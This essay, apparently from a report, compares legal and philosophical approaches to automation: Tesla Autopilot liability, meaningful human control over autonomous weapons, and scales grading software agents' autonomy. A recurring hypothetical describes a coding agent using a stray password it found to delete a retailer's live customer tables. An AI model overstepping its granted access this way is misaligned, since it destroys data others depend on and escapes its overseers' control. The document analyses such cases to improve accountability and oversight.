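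Tesla argued that no level 2 system could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that none of the three safeguards was standard in 2019 and that braking for objects outside the lane could cause rear-end collisions. Tesla has a stronger argument on causation, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. But one of them thought that the restrictions Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have locked him out of Autopilot that day.

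The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, objects to the punitive damages in particular. It argues that Autopilot met industry standards, including SAE's, and that a company that follows them cannot have shown the gross disregard for safety that Florida law requires. This argument is weak to the extent that it relies on J3016, because a car can meet the definition of level 2 and still be unsafe.

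The award may still be overturned or reduced on appeal. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of its latest update in July.

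Even if the verdict stands, most people hurt in Autopilot crashes could not easily win a similar one. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that most of the fatal crashes killed the Tesla's own driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, however poor the car's safeguards were. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which the article also recounts, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Tesla's liability therefore depends heavily on whether the victim was inside or outside the car, although the car's autonomy level is the same in both cases.

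### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom AutoVision News credits with the term "moral crumple zone", applied the idea to people who work alongside automated systems. When the system as a whole fails, the person can take the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Koopman used the term in his testimony for the practice of blaming drivers for crashes that technical faults started.

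Tempe fits the description quite well, although the operator failed in her duty to watch the road. The investigators criticised both her and Uber, but only she was convicted of a crime. McGee is a less sympathetic example because he overrode the speed limit and ignored repeated warnings.

An experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019 suggests that the tendency is widespread. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues gave almost 5,000 people accounts of fatal crashes in which two drivers shared control of a car. The primary driver did most of the driving, and the secondary driver was supposed to step in if something went wrong. The researchers varied which driver was a person and which was a machine, and included all-human and all-machine pairs for comparison.

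In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, participants blamed the secondary driver, whether human or machine, if that driver wrongly took control and caused the crash. When both drivers made a mistake, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, participants blamed the person more than the machine. They did so regardless of which was the primary driver, even though the driving levels separate the two arrangements. A car that brakes in an emergency for a human driver is at level 0, while a car that steers and brakes under a person's supervision is at level 2.

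Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, concluded that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to excuse the technology, so regulators might have to set safety rules. The verdict in *Benavides* partly supports him, because the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it did not excuse Tesla. Unlike the participants, who read short descriptions of a crash, the jurors heard about the missing safeguards, the 23 strikeouts and the company's marketing. People may well blame the machine more once they learn what its maker could have done differently, although one verdict cannot establish that.

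### Four operating modes

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Widen and Koopman propose replacing the levels, for legal purposes, with four modes: conventional, supervisory, autonomous and testing. They designed the modes for a state statute on when a person in an automated vehicle is partly at fault for a crash. Koopman (2022) uses slightly different names for the modes and explains who would be responsible in each.

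| Mode | What the person does | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Drives, with help from features such as emergency braking | The driver, as in any other car |
| Supervisory | Watches the road and steps in when necessary | The driver, unless the vehicle is defective |
| Autonomous | Has no duty to drive or watch | The manufacturer |
| Testing | Corrects an unfinished system, after special training | The organisation running the test |

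The testing mode addresses the first two failures. Uber's car in Tempe would have been in testing mode, so Uber would have been responsible for safety whatever level it claimed. Koopman also puts a vehicle in this mode if it might do something dangerous that an ordinary licensed driver couldn't correct, whatever the manufacturer intended. He thinks this includes most cars that can turn at junctions by themselves, though he admits that view is controversial. Someone would still have to judge how a car behaves, but a company could no longer settle who is responsible by declaring a level.

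Koopman requires effective driver monitoring when a car is in supervisory mode. He would also treat a car as defective if ordinary drivers have a worse safety record with its automated steering than without it. Under that approach, McGee would still bear much of the blame for his crash, but the lawyers would argue about whether Tesla's monitoring worked and whether the feature made drivers safer. Those questions relate much more directly to the danger than whether Autopilot was at level 2.

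*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) sets out the rules in statutory language. It creates a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver", which is negligent whenever it drives less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. Under Koopman's proposal to Congress, the manufacturer would be liable for that negligence. Someone hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light could then rely on the ordinary rules for careless driving without having to find a defect in the software. Koopman considers product liability claims for this technology expensive and difficult to pursue, and would keep them as a last resort.

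When control passes from the computer to a person, the statute would bar courts from finding the person even partly at fault for a crash during part of the takeover period. This resembles the British rule for a user-in-charge who receives a transition demand. It also answers the question that level 3 leaves open, but how well it does so depends on the length of the protected period. With a ten-second limit, the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study would have lost their protection before they had their hands on the wheel.

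### Whether special rules are premature

In April 2026 the libertarian Reason Foundation opposed a Missouri bill that would have assigned liability for both defects and negligent driving in autonomous vehicles. Its *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that judges can probably adapt existing law to automated driving, that no evidence shows existing rules falling short, and that legislators should act only once litigation reveals particular gaps. Dozens of states have authorised automated vehicles without writing special liability rules for them.

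*Benavides* supports this argument to some extent, because ordinary product liability law made the manufacturer liable even though the driver was formally responsible. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still pending. Widen and Koopman expect that, without a statute, courts will take a long time to settle the law and will reach different answers in different states. They seem right about the delay, at least, and a family with a smaller claim might never have found a lawyer willing to spend years on it.

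The foundation also points to the safety of driverless cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo covered 25.3 million miles with no human driver and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than with human drivers. Waymo's cars are at level 4, so these figures are another reason not to treat a higher level as a sign of greater danger. But they have little bearing on Widen and Koopman's hardest cases, because a car with nobody in the driving seat never has to hand control back to a distracted person.

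## What meaningful human control requires

A driving automation level describes how a person and a system divide the work, but not whether the person could have prevented a particular crash. The debate on autonomous weapons addresses that question more directly through the concept of meaningful human control, which requires people to control an automated system well enough to be answerable for what it does.

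### From a campaign phrase to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate about autonomous weapons through Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The British government had already promised that people would always control its weapons. Article 36 (2015) replied that this control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". That description also fits an engineer who clicks "approve" on whatever a coding agent proposes.

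Campaigners later used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to UN delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's group of experts, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise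 the control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but complains that Russia and the United States weakened the text. The draft that went into the final week had listed several components of control, including oversight by a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) also supported the draft, and singled out its ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

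States agreed on these words partly because they could read them differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record on the last day of the talks that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In November the convention's members met to decide what to do next. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The original phrase is still used outside the text. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued the same month, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

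The chair explained that whether a system fits the expert report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of the purpose its makers had in mind. The experts considered but did not adopt proposals based on design purpose. SAE chose the opposite rule for cars, where a feature's automation level records what the designer intended.

### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

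The United States has had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest in March 2026, and an update was pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

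The directive has no numbered levels. It sorts weapons by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; some missiles need no further guidance | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Required, except for some defensive uses |
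| Other autonomous | The weapon | Need not intervene | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A homing missile that nobody guides after launch can count as semi-autonomous, because the operator chose its target. A gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even while an operator watches it, ready to switch it off. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, a car does not travel autonomously if someone is watching it, ready to intervene.

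The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not a class, such as a model of tank. The UN experts drew much the same distinction. By analogy, an engineer who names three tables for deletion has selected the targets, while one who asks an agent to "remove unused test data" has described a class and left the selection to the agent. The directive would not apply to either case, even inside the Pentagon, because it excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace and anything that is not a weapon.

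The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", but some of its other requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt for more input. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the weapon will perform and which the operator must perform.

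Whether a weapon needs senior approval depends on its target and setting as well as its category. A supervised weapon that shoots down incoming missiles to protect a crewed ship is exempt, but a weapon with the same degree of autonomy would need approval if it targeted people. Target and setting are closer to what this field calls reach than to autonomy. Officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets change substantially.

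### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

Four months before the first version of the directive, the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, told the Pentagon to stop organising its work around autonomy levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) reports that the board thought the military was making too little use of autonomy.

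The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) argued that the many existing scales had done little to help designers. The scales focused attention on the computer, but results depended on how well the computer and its operator worked together. They also assumed that a system has one level at a time. A single level cannot accurately describe a drone that, in the same minute, holds its altitude without help, suggests a route for a person to accept and leaves the choice of target entirely to its crew.

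The Board proposed three questions in place of the levels, which Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, calls a three-facet framework. Designers were to ask:

- which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the mission commander and others in the hierarchy
- how the division of work between people and computers should change as a mission unfolds
- what a design gives up, for example when it gains efficiency in expected conditions at the cost of resilience in unexpected ones.

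The criticism applies well to coding agents. The retailer's agent might read files freely, ask before it installs a package and run database commands under a standing permission. But the Board was advising engineers, who can study each function. A regulator sorting thousands of products may accept a label too crude to help a designer, as long as it reflects how dangerous each product is well enough.

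### Tracking and tracing

Neither the diplomats nor the Pentagon explained what makes control meaningful. The most influential philosophical answer comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. The paper adapts both parts of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility to machines. In that account, people control their actions if the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own.

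Their first condition, tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. This includes how it would have behaved in other circumstances. A system that deletes a table nobody needs meets the condition only if it would have kept the table if somebody had needed it. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine, so a well-informed operator who refuses a bad command can be the part that responds to reasons.

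The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or even to be present, and a system can fail both while a person has a hand on the controls. Control in this sense is therefore distinct from direct operation, whereas most autonomy scales treat a loss of direct operation as a loss of control.

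### The deletion case under both conditions

In the original deletion case, the agent used a stray password to delete live customer tables. The company had a strong reason to keep those tables, because it owed the customers their orders, but nothing in the agent, its permissions or the procedures around it responded to that reason. The arrangement failed the tracking condition because the agent would have run the same command on any tables that looked the same, whether they held test data or customer records.

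It probably failed tracing too. The developer knew that agents generally use passwords they find, but knew nothing about this company's folders. Whoever stored the password knew that it opened the live database, but did not expect an agent to use it. The engineer knew what the task was for, but did not know that the agent could reach live data. No one person had all the necessary knowledge, though the three together did. A strict critic could answer that the company's administrator was "in a position to understand", since an hour's checking would have revealed the password, and the theory does not specify how much checking is required.

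Now suppose the agent asks first. It presents 40 commands on one screen, with table names but no indication of which database they belong to, and the engineer clicks "approve". The engineer knows who will get the blame but cannot tell from the screen what the commands will do, so there is still no one involved who understands the effects. The approval does not help with tracking either, because an engineer who cannot see that the tables are live cannot object that customers need them.

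Approval would work much better if the screen showed that the command affects the live database, that the table has 80,000 rows and that the latest order arrived four minutes ago. Almost anyone who saw this would stop before approving. Most scales would give the agent the same autonomy level with either screen, because it asks for approval in both cases.

An agent that runs unwatched can be under more meaningful human control than the agent with the poor approval screen. Suppose the company's data manager sets one up to run every night. Its login works only on a test server. It may quarantine a table that no program has read for 90 days, and a separate process deletes quarantined tables a month later. The data manager has tested the agent on copies of real tables, knows where it tends to judge badly and has accepted responsibility for its mistakes.

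This agent would be near the top of most autonomy scales because it chooses the tables, acts without approval and runs while everyone is asleep. It can still meet both conditions. Its limits respond to whether someone still uses a table, which is the main reason for keeping one, and the data manager understands both the agent and the responsibility. The tracking is imperfect because a table of test results needed only for an annual audit would look unused for most of the year, and the month in quarantine helps only if somebody notices in time. Whether the tracking is good enough depends on what the company would lose if such a table were deleted.

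### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a specification. *Meaningful human control* (2022), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert, van den Hoven and colleagues, tries to do so by proposing four properties, using automated vehicles and AI-based hiring as examples.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which covers both the conditions in which a feature works and the conditions in which people ought to let it run. A retailer, for example, might decide that no agent may delete records about real people, even if tests show that it would usually delete the right ones.

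People and the system should also have *compatible representations* of each other and of the task. The engineer thought the agent was connected to a test database, but it was connected to the live one, and neither had information that would have revealed the mismatch. The better approval screen supplies that information.

The third property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An engineer who has ten minutes to read 40 commands and no power to change the agent's login should not carry responsibility for the whole loss. This property guards against the moral crumple zone and also fixes a weakness in tracing, which requires only that some person understands the system. A company could meet that requirement on paper by teaching a junior employee how an agent works without giving them the power to stop it.

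Finally, there should be *explicit links* between what the system does and the actions of people who know they are responsible. For an agent, this would mean recording who assigned the task, set the permissions and approved the command for each deletion. A log that records only "agent deleted table" does not provide this link.

A company could check most of these properties before deployment, which it cannot do with a philosophical definition. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the moral domain and how much authority is enough.

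### Is the idea too vague to enforce?

The term "meaningful human control" does not make clear what people are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that Article 36 had specified control over individual attacks but that others soon dropped those words. They might have meant control over weapons in general, or over critical functions such as choosing targets. The term is also ambiguous when applied to software. An engineer may control the task but not individual tool calls, and the company may control only the permissions.

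If Turkey is right that "control and human judgment" adds nothing to existing law, a state could endorse the phrase without changing any of its weapons. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly argued that "meaningful human control" won wide support partly because states had not agreed on what it requires. She proposed keeping the term but using existing humanitarian law to set a minimum that every interpretation must meet.

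Defenders can also point out that law depends on vague standards. "Reasonable care" means little on its own, but courts have given it content through a long series of cases. Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver has worked similarly. The comparison has limits, because judges could compare defendants with many ordinary drivers and shopkeepers. They have no similar experience with people who supervise software agents, and the UN talks have no court that could build it up.

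Some of the vagueness comes from the theory itself, which does not specify whose reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), writing about cars that switch between human and automated driving, ordered reasons by how closely they connect to a system's behaviour. Immediate intentions are closest, followed by longer-term plans and then a society's general values. The retailer's agent followed the engineer's immediate intention to clear old data but defeated the company's plan to deliver its orders. This ordering makes the failure easier to describe, but it does not determine which reason should prevail when two conflict.

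Another objection is that a strict reading would prohibit widely accepted practices. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), cautioned against demanding more control over new weapons than soldiers have had over lawful older ones. For decades, companies have likewise run unattended scripts that delete old files. The tracking and tracing conditions handle this objection fairly well, because a script with a simple rule that its owner understands can meet both.

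Tracing is harder to measure than tracking. To test tracking, a tester could give an agent 100 tables with equally untidy names, half of them disposable and half containing records that a program still uses. An agent that deletes both kinds at the same rate is not responding to the reason for keeping the tables in use. An agent might pass this test, though, and still fail to respond to a reason the tester had not thought of. To test tracing, someone has to find out what a person understood. An investigator can reconstruct what was on the screen and whether the engineer had training, but after a serious mistake the engineer and the company may both have reasons to misstate what they knew.

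### Grades or a threshold

Tracking and tracing both come in degrees. An agent that spares 49 of the 50 tables in use responds to reasons better than one that spares 30, and a data manager who has tested an agent for a month understands it better than one who has only read the manual. Each condition could be scored.

The scores would not combine into a single scale. Suppose one company runs a careful agent whose only knowledgeable owner left two years ago, while another has an expert watching an erratic agent. The first is better on tracking and the second on tracing, and the theory provides no way to decide which company has more control. Any single number would depend on weights somebody had chosen, and could hide a failure on one condition behind a high score on the other. *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, which Enemark submitted to a committee of the British Parliament, describes a similar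 danger with weapons. People sometimes defend a system by saying it is not "fully autonomous", although automating only some of its functions may already reduce human control too far.

For legal purposes, meaningful human control therefore works as a threshold, with a minimum for each condition. The minimum can rise with the stakes, so a company would need to show much more control over an agent that moves customers' money than over one that sorts photographs. Like the Pentagon's reviews, a finding of meaningful human control would apply to a particular use and lapse when that use changed substantially. The nightly agent that qualified on the test server would have to qualify again before getting access to the live database.

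## The scales proposed for software agents

Researchers who grade software agents mostly use ordered scales, usually with five levels, rather than a single threshold. The four main scales measure different things: the role left to the user, the AI model's control over a program, a combination of control, breadth and access, and the AI's role as its capability grows. The same agent can therefore be correctly graded near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

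### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the user's remaining role. They illustrate the levels with an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and receives the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

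At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research, opens the browser and reads the reports. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page, but acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who edits the agent's draft plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any point. If the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to pursue the article.

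At level 3 the agent does most of the planning and the work. The user is a *consultant*, who comments on the plan and can pause the agent to request changes, but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts them only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what the final report should contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

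Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. That view suits a court quite well, because a developer can explain and defend a decision in a way that it could not explain a side effect of technical progress.

### Autonomy and agency

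Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, since they accept that software may not have intentions in the human sense. In their examples, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools.

One of those examples is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of another program and processes large numbers of calculations unsupervised. Its autonomy is high because it needs no user, but its agency is low because it can only calculate. If it worked on a company's invoices, it might get a total wrong, but it couldn't pay the wrong supplier. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

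Agency in this sense is close to reach, but the two can differ. The agent in the deletion case changed the database by running commands, and it would have used the same tool on a test database. The password it found extended its reach from disposable data to customer records without adding to its list of tools. An assessor who graded its agency from that list would have missed this change in reach, which was the most important change.

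The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose AI definitions are widely used in policy, defines "agency" differently. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD's February 2026 working paper on agents reserves the term for the capacity to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. A thermostat can act on its own without having this kind of agency. Giving the calculator agent a web browser would increase its agency as Feng and colleagues define it, but not under the OECD's definition.

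### The model's control over the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grade an agent by which decisions its code leaves to the model. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, adapts its five levels from an earlier scale.

The retailer's database can illustrate the levels. At the lowest, the model has no effect on what the program does next. It might write a description of each table, which the program then prints. At the next level, a *router* chooses between paths that programmers have written, such as one that archives a table and one that keeps it. At the *tool call* level, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs, such as "archive table 12". A *multi-step agent* also decides what to do next and when to stop, but it can only use existing functions. A *fully autonomous agent*, the highest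 level, writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues say that higher levels on their scale correspond to both less input from the user and less code from the developer, which often go together but don't have to. A coding agent that writes all of its own commands but needs the user to approve each one before running it requires very little developer code and a lot of user input. The scale records who controls which functions run, when and how, but not whether the user must approve them.

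Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risks to people increase with autonomy, so nobody should develop agents that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". To support this argument, they collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They listed the values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety, and considered how more autonomy would affect each one. Some effects are mixed. For example, a more autonomous agent can help its user more, but it can also replace an employee.

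The paper's reasoning about accuracy is persuasive. A model at the tool call level may pick the wrong tool, while in a multi-step agent one mistake can lead to others. But the paper argues from mechanisms and does not measure how much harm agents cause at each level. Its argument gives good reason to think that a particular agent becomes riskier as it gains control, but is a weaker basis for comparing two agents with different reach.

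The top level also now includes many agents. Any coding agent, in the usual sense of the term, writes and executes code, so the scale does little to distinguish one from another. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" might distinguish them, since a company can restrict where the code runs, but the level descriptions leave it out.

### Breadth, control and access

The scale with the most direct legal purpose first appeared in a workshop paper. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Autonomy*, proposed it to structure discussions of liability, and Interface published a fuller version the following year. It combines three variables:

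- whether the agent handles narrow, predefined tasks or broad, open-ended goals
- whether the user or the system decides when the agent acts and how it completes a task
- whether the agent works in a closed system, in a limited set of domains or in an open environment such as the whole web.

Agents at levels 1 and 2 perform a few narrow tasks under substantial oversight. Level 3 agents make more advanced decisions but have a fairly limited range of actions. Level 4 agents pursue broad goals, possibly with built-in checks such as restricted web domains, approval of plans and sign-off for transactions. Level 5 agents have very open-ended access, and people have few opportunities to intervene.

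Interface revised its table after the Hugging Face scale appeared, and pointed out that the Hugging Face scale leaves out access to the world and the user's role. Including access brings Interface's scale closer to what makes an agent dangerous, but it also makes some agents hard to place. The calculator agent has a narrow task and works in a closed system, which suggests level 1, but it decides how to act with no user present, which suggests level 5. An agent fits clearly into one level only when all three variables rise together, and otherwise someone has to decide which variable counts most.

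Interface acknowledges that measuring autonomy is an open research problem. A good test would have to cover an agent's capabilities, its tools and deployment constraints, and how people interact with it.

### Autonomy and capability

Morris and colleagues (2023) included autonomy in a broader scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, summarises the scheme, whose performance grades run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman". Morris and colleagues suggest that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as they become more capable.

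One scale defines five autonomy levels by the role of the AI. At the lowest level, the AI is a *tool* that handles routine parts of a task a person fully controls. A *consultant* does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it. A *collaborator* is an equal partner, and an *expert* drives the work while the person gives guidance and feedback. The top level, *agent*, is fully autonomous, and most products sold as agents would fall below it.

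Each of the first four levels comes with an example of a risk. At level 1, people may lose their writing skills by relying on a tool, and at level 2, a recommendation system may manipulate them. At level 3, they may become attached to a digital companion, and at level 4, expert systems may displace workers on a large scale. These are different kinds of harm rather than increasing degrees of one kind, and none resembles the loss of a database. A regulator worried about manipulation would therefore concentrate on level 2.

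Feng and colleagues object to tying autonomy to capability, because a powerful model can make an effective agent at any level of autonomy. Tying the two together also draws attention away from incompetent agents that nobody checks, which are a greater safety concern than competent ones with the same freedom.

The table sets the four scales side by side, numbering the Hugging Face levels from the bottom.

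| Level | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls | Interface: breadth, control and access | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Nothing in the program's flow | Narrow tasks, substantial oversight | Tool |
| 2 | Collaborator | Which path the program takes | Narrow tasks, substantial oversight | Consultant |
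| 3 | Consultant | Which function runs, and with what inputs | More advanced decisions, limited range of actions | Collaborator |
| 4 | Approver | What to do next and when to stop | Broad goals, possibly with built-in checks | Expert |
| 5 | Observer | Writing and running new code | Broad goals, open-ended access, little oversight | Agent |

### Grading the agent in the deletion case

The developer of the coding agent in the deletion case could ship it with any of three approval settings. Under the strictest setting, the engineer approves every command. Under the middle setting, the agent reads and searches freely but asks for approval before it deletes anything. Under the loosest setting, the agent never asks for approval. The model, the instruction and the password are the same in all three.

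According to PPC Land, the OECD paper describes four levels of action autonomy: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. A scale by Mirsky (2025) runs from level 0 to level 5. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email, manage files and run commands, a level 2 agent on this scale can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. A level 3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person.

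The grades below are a best reading of each scale's descriptions.

| Scale | Approval of every action | Approval of deletions only | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1 or 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Interface | Between 2 and 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OECD action autonomy | Acts if approved | Acts if approved for deletions, otherwise acts unless stopped | Acts unless stopped, or with no human involvement |
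| Mirsky | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The strictest setting produces the most disagreement. Feng and colleagues require approval before actions at level 1, which fits this setting, but they also require the user to manage the planning, and here the agent chose the tables and decided how to delete them. At level 4, the user can specify which actions need approval, and could specify all of them. The agent therefore fits level 1 if approval matters most and level 4 if planning does. The levels are defined as if a user who approves every action also plans the work, but an engineer with a coding agent often only approves.

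On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the agent counts as an expert even under the strictest setting, because it drives the work and the engineer only responds. Of Interface's three variables, the heavy oversight suggests level 1 or 2, while the agent's open-ended work and its access to a live database suggest level 4 or 5.

Switching approval off moves the agent to the top of three scales, though it only partly matches level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale. A level 4 agent asks the user for a password it needs, while a level 5 agent looks for a way around the obstacle. Using a password it found in a folder is level 5 behaviour. But the user of a level 5 agent can do nothing except switch it off. If the engineer can still type "stop, not those tables" halfway through the task, the agent has less autonomy than level 5 but lacks the approval step that level 4 requires.

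Mitchell and colleagues' scale gives the agent the same grade under every setting, because the agent always writes and runs its own commands. Their argument is more flexible, since they prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control, and an agent that needs approval for every command could count as one. Mirsky's grade also stays the same, because the approval prompt is part of the surrounding software and appears whether or not the agent has recognised a problem. An agent that stopped by itself because the tables looked live would rise to level 3. Mirsky's scale treats knowing when to ask for help as a sign of greater autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues generally associate more requests for help with less autonomy.

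The OECD levels avoid some of these difficulties because they describe one action at a time. Under the middle setting, the agent needs approval to delete a table but not to search for one, and both facts can be recorded. The drawback is that the agent no longer has a single grade. The loosest setting is also ambiguous, because whether the agent "acts unless stopped" depends on whether the engineer is watching.

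The scales can even rank two agents in opposite orders, so no conversion table could translate one scale into the other. Suppose the retailer also has a cleaning agent that runs overnight with nobody present. It can only list, archive, and restore tables, using three functions that the company's programmers wrote. Feng and colleagues' scale would put it at level 5, above the coding agent that needs approval for every command. Mitchell and colleagues' scale would put it at level 4, below that coding agent, because the cleaning agent cannot write new code.

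In this pair, the Hugging Face order reflects the danger better. The worst the overnight cleaning agent can do is archive a table that someone needs, and somebody can restore it in the morning, while a tired engineer might approve a permanent deletion by the coding agent. If the cleaning agent could also pay invoices and the coding agent worked only on a scratch copy, the order based on the user's role would reflect the danger better.

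Changing the agent's reach has the opposite effect from changing its approval settings. It greatly changes the harm but hardly changes the level. If the stray password had opened only a test database, the retailer would have lost nothing of value, but the grades for the user's role, the model's control and the AI's role would have stayed the same. Only Interface counts access to outside systems, so its grade might have been lower. Feng and colleagues would call this a change in agency or environment. They provide no levels for either, although their proposed certificates would apply only to a particular set of tools and a particular environment.

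### How far usage has converged

By 2026 there was some agreement on what an agent is. The OECD paper reviewed 18 sources, and all of them mentioned objectives and outputs (for agents, usually actions). Most also mentioned autonomy, and many mentioned influence on the environment and the ability to adapt.

Companies still emphasise different features when they define agents. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition focuses on models that direct their own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's wording, like Feng and colleagues' scale, is about working without the user, while Anthropic's, like the Hugging Face scale, is about what the model controls.

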